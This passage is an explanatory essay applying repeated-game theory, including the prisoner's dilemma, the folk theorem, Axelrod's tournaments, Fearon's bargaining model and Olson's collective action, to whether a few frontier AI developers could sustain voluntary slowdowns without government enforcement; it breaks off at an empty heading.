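# Repeated interaction and reputation as grounds for cooperation among a few AI developers

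## The argument that a few AI companies can hold one another back

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have long found cooperation between selfish rivals puzzling when they meet only once, but much less so when they expect to meet again. Since the 1980s, scholars have applied this idea to arms control, trade and price-fixing. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These writers argue that a small number of companies that compete repeatedly could hold one another to restraint that requires sacrifice, without a government forcing them.

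Restraint here means slowing development, delaying a release or spending on safety even though doing so weakens one's own competitive position. The question is whether companies would do this if nobody made them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it gave up competitive ground when it paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September 2026, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). A company that holds back while its rivals do not may lose customers and researchers, and may not make the world any safer. When the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace that same month, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The approach the company heads endorsed is usually called pacing, which means holding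 the growth of AI capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances, while racing means developing as fast as possible.

The companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Chinese ones are Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, with Tencent and Xiaomi close behind. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI of Paris, is a doubtful case.

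The number of leading AI companies depends on the cutoff. On the October index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a best score of 58. Google's best model scored 50 and Moonshot's 46. The site Arena ranks models by users' blind votes, which measure taste more than ability. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba filled all twenty places in its top tens for general use and front-end coding in the last week of November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

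### The game in a single round

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested suspects who can each get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. In the AI version, two companies, A and B, each choose either to cooperate by exercising restraint or to cheat by racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

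| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are points for how well a company does overall, and only their order and rough proportions matter. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual cheating is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither company gains by departing alone.

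For the table to be a dilemma, the payoffs must rank in the order 5, 3, 1, 0, and mutual cooperation must yield more than taking turns cheating each other (3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0). For AI, the part of this order most open to doubt is that 3 exceeds 1, meaning that companies would rather all pace themselves than all race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two players get 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 point each if both develop safely. Economists call a game like this Deadlock, and within a round it gives the players no reason to want a truce. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe players accumulate a risk of ruin. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, while two who always develop unsafely expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance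 of escaping ruin. These expected scores are equal when the chance of ruin is about 13% (1 − 59/68), and below that both players do better if both race. The exact figure depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose, but outside the laboratory, too, whether developers face a dilemma depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Managers who think the danger is small are not in a prisoner's dilemma, so a theory of how to escape one does not help them.

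With more than two companies, the problem becomes one of providing a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good. Suppose there are five companies. Each loses 10 by holding back, and its restraint is worth 4 to every company in the group, including itself. If all five hold back, each gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. A company that races while the other four hold back gains 16 and loses nothing. If all five race because they expect to gain more that way, each gets zero.

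### What repetition adds

Now let the companies play the same table round after round. Game theorists call the single round the stage game. To compare a gain today with gains later, they use a discount factor, written δ: a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round from now is worth today, including the chance that there is a next round. Unbroken cooperation in the table is then worth

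3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If managers value a point next round at 0.9 of a point today and are certain there will be a next round, δ is 0.9 and cooperation is worth 30 points. If they put the chance of a next round at 95%, δ falls to 0.855 and the value to about 21. If they put it at 50%, δ is 0.45 and the value is about 5.5, barely more than the 5 they could get at once by cheating. The influence of expected future dealings on a present choice is called "the shadow of the future", a phrase that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous with his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

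Repetition lets a company base its conduct on what the other did before. It can adopt the strategy "I will hold back as long as you do," which is impossible in a single round. The threat to stop holding back deters the other company only if the one making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Game theorists therefore look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating alone after any possible history, including histories in which somebody has cheated.

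Even when the companies interact repeatedly, if each expects the others to race in every round, its best reply is to do the same. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but cooperation is not the only stable outcome or necessarily the more likely one.

The argument for self-enforced restraint among AI companies then rests on five premises:

1. The companies are few.
2. They meet repeatedly, and nobody knows which meeting will be the last.
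3. They can see one another's conduct.
4. They can answer it.
5. None can leave the game for good.

If all five hold and the companies value the future enough, each can make cheating unprofitable for the others, and restraint can last without an outside enforcer.

Each company's choice matters more when there are only a few. If one of five companies drops out of a truce, the other four notice and know whom to blame, whereas one of five hundred could leave unnoticed. Each company in a small group also gets a larger share of the benefits of its own restraint, which is the core of the economist Mancur Olson's theory of small groups.

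Companies that meet repeatedly have later profits to lose if they cheat. The AI companies do meet often, at least in the market. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models between them in 2026 up to 18 November, close to one a week, with 12 of those in the final six weeks, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). First place also changes. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But the number of releases overstates the number of rounds that matter here, because many of the 44 are small, cheap versions of a larger model. The decisions that determine whether companies hold back, such as when to begin a big training run, come up far less often.

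The argument assumes visibility because a company can only respond to conduct it knows about. Outsiders can test a released model within days, but a training run inside a company's own data centres leaves no comparable trace, and neither does the unannounced loss of half a safety team's staff. A company must also be able to punish the conduct it discovers. In the table, this means reducing a cheating company's payoff from 3 points to 1 in later rounds, which a rival too far behind to race effectively cannot do. Punishment is also awkward in this industry because the most obvious way to punish a company for racing is to race.

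The last premise rules out cases in which a company could cheat without fear of later punishment. If cheating lets a company win outright, its rivals never get the chance to punish it. A company near bankruptcy poses a similar problem, because its managers may not care what rivals do next year if they do not expect to still be in business.

### How the argument reached AI

The best-known early treatment considered a single round of competition. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing as researchers at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, because a company that cuts its spending gains on its rivals and gives them a reason to cut theirs. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which companies could do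 while still competing over everything else.

They then asked when it is rational for a company to cooperate, given the probability p that its rival will. The answer is when the expected payoff from cooperating exceeds the expected payoff from cheating. With the numbers in the table above, the condition is

3p + 0(1 − p) > 5p + 1(1 − p), or 3p > 1 + 4p,

which no probability satisfies. Cheating is ahead by 1 + p. Trust alone even makes matters slightly worse, since the surer a company is that its rival will hold back, the more it gains by racing.

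So the payoffs have to change. Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the table. High trust means a higher p. Shared upside raises the 3 that both get from cooperating. Low exposure raises the 0 of the company that is cheated, and low advantage lowers the 5 of the one that cheats. Shared downside lowers the 1 that both get when both race. Suppose customers leave any company that cheats on a cautious rival, which cuts the 5 to 2. The condition becomes 3p > 1 + p, so cooperating is the better choice whenever p is above one half, and trust can now change what a company chooses.

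One reader of the paper soon objected that the model had only one round, while the same companies would deal with one another for years, and repeated games behave very differently. The reader also made a point that bears on the premise about visibility. If players never learn what the others did in earlier rounds, a repeated game is no different from a single one, so the reader argued that transparency belongs on the list as a sixth factor.

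The objection is fair, but Askell and colleagues anticipated much of it. They wrote that a real race to the bottom would unfold over many interactions, and that repeated problems are generally easier to solve because players have reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation. They therefore expected their one-round analysis to err towards pessimism. They also gave the main reason to doubt that repetition will help, noting in a footnote that responsible development may be more like a one-shot game if AI progress is very rapid. That caveat matters more now, seven years later, because the leading companies report that AI speeds up their research.

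Askell and colleagues also worried about whether companies would cooperate with nobody forcing them. They compared two American attempts at industry self-regulation: Responsible Care, in the chemicals industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. Two schemes in very different industries are limited evidence, but companies in the more successful one are not left to police themselves.

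Economists have since added repeated interaction to their models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Disaster threatens both when capabilities outrun safety. Over a middle range of conditions, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the ambiguity noted above remains in a more realistic setting. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time.

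### The order of the tests

The argument fails if future profits are worth less than the gain from cheating now, so that comparison comes first. The next questions are how the size of the group affects cooperation and whether a danger that threatens all the companies at once makes restraint easier to sustain. These tests assume that companies can detect cheating and respond to it, so that assumption needs checking too, as does what a reputation for keeping one's word adds. Even a favourable result could be undone because one company might win permanently, newcomers might take the business that the others forgo, or competition law might forbid the arrangement. The slowdown that companies announced in autumn 2026 is the case for testing the argument.

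The implications depend on which test fails. If cheating pays even after the worst punishment rivals can inflict, or if nobody can detect it, the companies face the same incentives as in a one-round game, and a promise of restraint gives little assurance on its own. If newcomers can enter, the existing companies might all keep their promises to one another and still fail to slow the technology. A legal obstacle could be the easiest to remove, but that would take a government, and the argument was meant to show that the companies could restrain one another without one. A failed test would not prove that the companies will race, since conviction, fear of lawsuits or pressure from customers may still hold them back. It would mean that the prospect of meeting again is not what restrains them, and that anyone counting on their restraint should find out what does.

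## Are future profits worth more than cheating now?

A company that breaks a truce gains at once but loses later, when its rivals stop holding back too. Whether cheating is worth it depends on the size of the gain and the loss, and on how much managers value future profits. Two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 did much to popularise the view that a long future favours cooperation.

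### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had written on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly against one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980) describes the tournament. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the previous section's table. Two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 points each, and two that cheated throughout would score 200 each.

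Tit for tat, the simplest program, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, just ahead of the runner-up's 500. The eight programs that never cheated first took the first eight places, each averaging 472 or more, while the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), drew 62 entrants, who could study the results of the first. He hid the length of each match so that nobody could plan to cheat in the last round. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod thought it won because it never cheats first, answers cheating at once, goes back to cooperating as soon as the other side does, does not try to outscore its opponent, and is easy for opponents to understand.

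Later research has somewhat weakened the case for tit for tat. It can never outscore the program it is playing, because it cheats only in reply, so it wins tournaments by earning a high total across many different partners. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied a different format to the scores from the first tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11% of the time, well behind two other programs that won 30% and 25%. But those two programs also never cheated first, and the eight programs that never did so won 99.7% of the finals between them.

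Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the second tournament a similar review in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They got the surviving 1979 code working again and ran the event 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate version of it that tries to escape from long bouts of mutual retaliation won 31%. They concluded that the original field of entrants had suited tit for tat unusually well. In a far larger tournament of every strategy they could find, described in *A new preprint* (2025), the best of Axelrod's entrants came only 16th. Almost all of the programs ahead of it had learned to play by trial and error.

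Tit for tat is not the best strategy in general, although cooperating first, retaliating against cheating and being willing to forgive have held up as good habits. But the tournaments don't answer the most important question for the AI companies, which is how short the future can get before cooperation stops being worthwhile. In the second tournament, Axelrod gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9965. With a future that long, cheating a partner who will retaliate is almost never worthwhile. The companies have no organiser to guarantee them hundreds of further rounds.

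### How long the future has to be

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T (temptation) is the 5 that a company gets by racing while its rival holds back. R (reward) is the 3 that each gets when both hold back. P (punishment) is the 1 that each gets when both race. S (sucker's payoff) is the 0 that a company gets by holding back while its rival races.

Suppose company B plays grim trigger, so that it holds back until A races even once and then races for ever. If A always holds back, it earns R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ). If A races, it earns T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

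R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is δ = 2/4, or 0.50. By cheating, A gains 2 extra points today but loses 2 points in every later round. The gain and loss balance at this threshold because all the later rounds together then weigh as much as one round today (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1).

B has no harsher punishment than this within the game, because A can always secure 1 point a round by racing. If the discount factor is below 0.50, no strategy of B's would make steady restraint worthwhile for A. The threshold depends on the payoffs and rises with the number of companies in the truce. If mutual racing gave each company 2 points instead of 1, because the companies did not find it very harmful, the threshold would be 0.67.

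Tit for tat punishes less and so needs a longer future. A company facing it can race, accept one round of punishment while holding back, and then race again. Over each pair of rounds it earns T and then S, where steady cooperation would have earned R twice. Cooperation is at least as good when R + δR ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

That is 2/3, or about 0.67. Racing in every round gives the same payoffs against tit for tat as against grim trigger, so the earlier condition applies too. Axelrod showed that when both conditions hold, no strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating with it.

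Each strategy has a weakness as a threat. Suppose A has just raced and B, playing tit for tat, is due to retaliate. If B retaliates, the two companies will take turns racing from then on, and B will earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets the matter go, it will earn 3 in every round. B does better by letting it go when δ is above 0.67, so a long future makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player but also makes that player less willing to retaliate. In the previous section's terms, a pair of tit-for-tat players is not subgame-perfect. Grim trigger avoids this problem, since racing is the best reply to a company that will race for ever. But it ends all future cooperation over one offence, or one misreading of a rival's conduct. Both companies would then gain by agreeing to start afresh, and if A expects that to happen, the threat deters it less.

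### Patience and the chance of another round

The discount factor, δ, is the managers' patience multiplied by the chance of another round. If managers discount profits by 15% a year and a round lasts six months, a point next round is worth 1/√1.15, or about 0.93, of a point today. If they also put the chance that the relationship lasts another six months at 60%, δ is 0.93 × 0.60, or about 0.56. Steady restraint is then worth 6.8 points, compared with 6.3 for cheating on a rival that plays grim trigger and 7.3 for racing every other round against a rival that plays tit for tat. At this δ, grim trigger is therefore enough to make restraint the better choice, but tit for tat is not.

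The chance of continuing matters more here than the managers' impatience. The managers would have to discount the future by more than 44% a year before impatience alone pushed δ below 0.50, but the chance of continuing only has to slip from 60% to below 54%. Because that chance compounds, a 60% chance of lasting six months becomes a 36% chance of lasting a year and a 13% chance of lasting two. Cooperation is much easier for managers who expect to face the same rivals for years. If the chance of continuing is 90% per half-year, δ is about 0.84 and both strategies work.

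Bankruptcy, a merger, a government takeover or an irreversible win by one company could end the relationship. Many people in the industry take the last possibility seriously. Managers who believe that extremely powerful AI will arrive within two years and settle the contest expect the relationship to be short. They are often also the managers most worried about the danger, so the belief that gives them a reason to want a truce also weakens one of the incentives that might sustain it.

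The length of a round also matters. In practice, a round is the time a cheat can profit before rivals find out and respond. The next table changes only that time, keeping the same managers, 15% rate and 36% chance of the relationship lasting a year. It assumes that the payoffs for each round grow in proportion to its length, so the thresholds stay at 0.50 and 0.67.

| Time rivals take to respond | Patience | Chance of continuing | δ | Grim trigger works | Tit for tat works |
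|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| 3 months | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| 6 months | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.56 | yes | no |
| 1 year | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.31 | no | no |

With these numbers, a truce that would hold easily if rivals responded to cheating within a month cannot hold if they take a year. Nobody has measured the inputs for real AI companies, so we don't know which row of the table applies to them. Still, the table suggests that faster detection and response could make up for a lot of doubt about the future.

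All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the companies did know, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting every player pay a sum to a neutral intermediary in each round. The intermediary returns the money at the end only to players who have kept to the agreement. The threat of losing this growing deposit replaces the threat of losing future profits, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can sustain cooperation in games of only two or three rounds. AI companies could in principle do something similar, but they would need an intermediary whom they all trusted to keep a cheating company's money, which is partway to having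 an outside enforcer.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The threshold for grim trigger is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because many game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. James Friedman proved a version in 1971. He showed that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than they would get from an equilibrium of the single round. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result, under mild conditions, to payoffs that give each player more than the worst the others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both minimums are 1 point a round.

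The theorem therefore covers many outcomes besides the one in which both companies always hold back. Suppose A holds back in every round, while B holds back in two rounds out of three and races in the third. A averages 2 points a round and B about 3.7. Both get more than 1, so if they are patient enough, this lopsided arrangement can also be an equilibrium, in which A tolerates B's racing because the alternative is worse. The reverse arrangement can be an equilibrium too, as can any number of arrangements in between.

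Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the companies are, so the folk theorem gives no reason to expect restraint rather than racing. Fudenberg and Maskin later conceded that the theory "does not make sharp predictions" (quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey of what people do when they play these games for money).

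### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. After each round of a repeated game, the game continued with a fixed probability that everyone knew, so the experimenters controlled the discount factor directly. When a game ended, the subjects usually played again with a new partner.

By the seventh game, about 14% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with about 49% when it was high enough. So the theoretical threshold matters a great deal, but about half of the subjects still cheated in the first round when the discount factor was above it.

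The survey suggests why. The threshold for grim trigger assumes that a player is certain that the other is playing grim trigger, and real players are not certain. A company that holds back while its rival races from the start loses the sucker's payoff, which does not appear in that threshold at all. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter test, known as risk dominance. A player thinks it equally likely that the other will play grim trigger or cheat in every round, and the test asks whether grim trigger is still the better choice. In the letters used above, it is when

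δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S),

which is 0.60 with the standard payoffs. By the seventh game 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round where the test was met and 16% where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but failed this stricter test, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a single round.

The managers in the worked example, with a δ of 0.56, are in that gap. If B is playing grim trigger, A gains about 0.5 points by playing it too instead of racing. If B races from the start, A loses 1 point by not racing. Holding back therefore makes sense only if A is at least 65% sure that B is playing grim trigger. At a δ of 0.9, which gives future rounds more weight, A would need to be only about 6% sure. In the one-round game, A does better by racing however much it trusts B.

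The comparison between laboratory subjects and AI companies is weakest on experience, which made a big difference in the laboratory. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would lift first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. People learned to cheat when the game was likely to end soon and to cooperate when it was likely to continue, but this took many games with many partners. The companies are playing their first game, and if a truce between them broke down badly, they might not get a second. Their history as rivals may partly substitute for experience with earlier games. Subjects whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the same way with the next one.

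Other findings transfer better to companies. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, intelligence or training in economics made people cooperate more where cooperation was an equilibrium. People seem to have cooperated mainly because it earned them more. That is encouraging, since few people expect companies to be altruistic. Most subjects used one of three simple strategies, which were always cheating, grim trigger and tit for tat. When subjects knew the number of rounds in advance, they often cooperated early on and stopped near the end.

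These were two-player games for modest sums, and each player saw exactly what the other had done. Cooperation should be harder for five companies that can't see each other's conduct clearly than it was for these pairs of students. Also, 73% of the subjects came from studies that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped write, although they report that their main results hold in other people's data.

### A long future also makes terms harder to settle

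The discussion so far treats holding back as a single, obvious action, but rivals have to decide what they are agreeing to before anyone can keep or break the agreement. The political scientist James Fearon argued that a long future has opposite effects on reaching an agreement and enforcing it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he modelled two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal and enforce it with grim trigger.

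The enforcement half gives the familiar result that a deal holds more easily when the states care more about the future, detect cheating faster and gain less from it. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the side that does worse has less to lose by breaking it. With the table's payoffs, a company needs a δ of at least 0.50 to keep to a truce that gives it 3 a round, and at least 0.63 if the truce gives it 2.5.

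In the bargaining half, each state holds out for the deal it prefers and hopes the other will give in first. Until one does, they do not cooperate, and both are worse off. Suppose two AI companies could agree to either of two truces. One gives A 3.5 points a round and B 2.5, and the other gives the reverse. While they argue, both race and get 1. If A gives in now, it gets 2.5 in every round. If it holds out for one more round, it loses 1.5 points and has some chance of gaining an extra point in every round after that. When δ is 0.7, waiting is worthwhile only if A thinks B is at least 64% likely to give in during that round. When δ is 0.9, a 17% chance is enough. Both companies reason this way, so the more they care about the future, the longer they are likely to keep arguing and racing.

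In Fearon's model, if the dispute is not settled at once, the expected time to agreement is

(x − y) / (r [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the first state's payoffs from the better and the worse deal, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses each year without a deal. A lower r means a longer shadow of the future. The rate appears in the denominator, so the expected delay grows without limit as r falls towards zero. In Fearon's own example, with x = 1, y = 0, both costs equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If the rate were 5%, the expected delay would be two years and the chance of agreement within one year would be about 39%.

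Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have made arms control easy to enforce once they could monitor it, but they raced anyway. Fearon points to a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up without getting enough in return. On this reading, he disliked the cost of the race but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. Other scholars think that most American officials simply preferred an arms race to any treaty they could get. That would make it a game of Deadlock, with no truce worth bargaining over. The evidence does not conclusively settle which reading is right.

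Fearon's result also depends on there being only two possible deals. If the parties can offer compromises and each knows what the other would accept, they agree at once in standard bargaining models. If each is unsure of the other's limits, long delays are possible again, because a party may hold out to show that it can bear the delay. So his argument shows that a long future can delay agreement, not that it always will.

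Leading and lagging AI companies disagree about where to stop. One possible rule is a common ceiling, under which nobody trains a model above a certain level of capability. If the ceiling is set at today's best model, the leader gives up its next model, while a company six months behind can continue until it catches up. Another is a common rate, under which everyone slows down by the same proportion, which keeps the leader ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. Laggards should therefore prefer the ceiling, while leaders should prefer the rate. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather have either rule than a race. But if they expect the rule to last for years, each has a lot to gain by holding out for the one it prefers. A leader has a further reason to resist the ceiling, because a rival that has caught up may demand better terms and cannot credibly promise now that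 it won't.

In Fearon's model, the side that loses less from having no agreement tends to hold out longer and get better terms. Among AI companies, that would often be the one least worried about the danger of racing. A company that thinks disaster is likely would accept poor terms to avoid it, and a rival that knows this can wait. Companies could reduce this advantage by compromising, for example on a capability ceiling slightly above the leader's current model, but they would first need a shared way to measure capability.

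Vague promises may also be a warning sign. Fearon expects that governments which doubt they could enforce a deal will not bargain seriously over its terms, and will perhaps sign something general for political reasons. If AI companies endorse "responsible" development without specifying a level, a rate or a date, they may not have worked out the details yet, or they may not expect any details to hold.

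Fearon's model also implies that short agreements should be easier to reach than long ones, since less depends on the exact terms. Governments regularly make brief deals to steady a currency but can spend decades failing to settle a border. A pause of a few weeks should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent ceiling on capability. But a published end date gives the pause a known last round, so the companies have a reason to comply until then only if they expect to keep dealing with one another afterwards.

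## Is the group small enough?

Two companies can watch and respond to each other directly. With five or ten, each may hope that the others will hold back so that it doesn't have to. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) is the standard account of this problem. Olson argued, against a common assumption, that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it, because a self-interested member of a group has reason to let the others provide a public good. Economists call this free riding. Olson thought that small groups could sometimes overcome the problem, and he worked out when.

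### When one company will act alone

Suppose one company's restraint is worth V to all the companies together and costs that company C. If the company's share of the group's gain is F, it receives F × V. It is better off holding back, even if nobody else does, when

F × V > C, or F > C / V.

If an action gains the group 100 and the company that takes it loses 30, the threshold share of the gain is 30%. A company with a 40% share gains 40 and loses 30, so it acts alone. If four companies have 25% each, any one of them would gain 25 and lose 30, so none acts alone, even though the group would be 70 better off if one did.

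The share here is a share of the benefit, not of the market. A company with a large business to lose in an AI disaster, or in the public backlash after one, benefits more from preventing it. The public's benefit does not count towards V, because the companies do not collect it.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, as the 40% company does. In an intermediate group, such as the four equal companies, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that the others notice when one stops contributing. A latent group, such as a country's taxpayers, is so large that nobody notices. Olson expected latent groups to provide nothing without coercion or "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on what each member does.

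There are few enough AI companies to notice one another's releases, so they are not a latent group. Nobody has measured how much each would gain from restraint, but if none gains enough to act alone, they are an intermediate group. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good, and would need at least tacit coordination to do so. In the example, two of the four equal companies could split the cost, each paying 15 and gaining 25, but every company would rather be one of the two that pay nothing.

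A privileged group usually provides too little. Suppose the first month of delaying a release is worth 100 to the group, the second 80, the third 60, the fourth 40 and the fifth 20, while each month costs the delaying company 30. The group would do best with a delay of four months. But the company with the 40% share gains 40 from the first month, 32 from the second and only 24 from the third, so it stops after two, having gained 72 at a cost of 60. If three other companies have 20% each, each gains 36 at no cost.

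Olson described a tendency for "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he did not mean the word as a moral judgment. He thought it might help explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. A group's largest member also bargains from a weak position. It can threaten to stop contributing unless the others join in, but it would lose more than they would if it carried out the threat, so they have little reason to believe it. The AI company that gains most from restraint might therefore find it hardest to make its rivals share the burden.

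A group with two large members can fail to act. If two companies each have a 40% share, either would gain 10 by acting alone, but 40 if the other acted instead. Olson conceded that each might wait for the other, although he doubted that they would make this mistake permanently. In a field that moves as fast as AI, even a temporary wait could use up most of the time that restraint was meant to provide.

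### If one company can spoil it

So far, each company's restraint has made every company safer by a fixed amount. That is a reasonable assumption if each company's systems could separately cause an accident. It is a poor one if the danger depends on the most advanced model anywhere. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of what people contribute. For a weakest-link good it is the smallest contribution, and for a best-shot good it is the largest. Hirshleifer wrote the weakest-link rule as

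X = min xᵢ,

where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone gets.

To apply this to AI, suppose every company could reach a capability level of 100 this year, but company i stops at cᵢ. Its restraint is xᵢ = 100 − cᵢ. The most advanced model is at the highest cᵢ, so it falls short of 100 by the smallest xᵢ. If four companies stop at 80 and a fifth goes on to 100, the most advanced model is still at 100, and the four have each given up 20 levels without making anyone safer.

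The next table gives one company's payoff in a single round of the earlier five-company example, where holding back costs a company 10 and gives each of the five a benefit of 4. In the weakest-link version, each company gets the same total benefit of 20, but only if all five hold back.

| Other companies holding back | Additive: hold back | Additive: race | Weakest link: hold back | Weakest link: race |
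|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0 |

If each company that races adds separately to the danger, a company always does better by racing. If restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that one company racing removes the benefit for everyone, a company does better by holding back when the other four do. Everyone holding back is then an equilibrium even in a single round, but so is everyone racing.

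Each company must be confident in all the others. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four rivals will also hold back. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be about 84% likely to hold back (0.84⁴ is about 0.5). With nine rivals, each must be about 93% likely.

There is some evidence that people free ride less on weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their subjects moved one after another, while AI companies often have to decide on a training run without knowing what their rivals have decided. Companies also know their own costs better than their rivals'. Barbieri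 and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a weakest-link good under that condition and found several equilibria, all inefficient.

The weakest-link version also assumes that a company racing alone gains nothing except the 10 it saves by not holding back. If it also wins customers worth more than 10 from its rivals, it does better by racing even when all the others hold back, and the companies are in a dilemma again.

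Not all AI dangers are of the weakest-link type. The risk of criminals misusing released models probably grows with the number of capable models they can use, so one company's caution would help somewhat whatever the others do. Research into safety methods can be closer to a best-shot good, since a method that one company publishes can protect everyone's models. One large company might pay for such research alone, but even a large company could not limit the capability of the most advanced model if a rival were about to overtake it.

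### The exception for a leader

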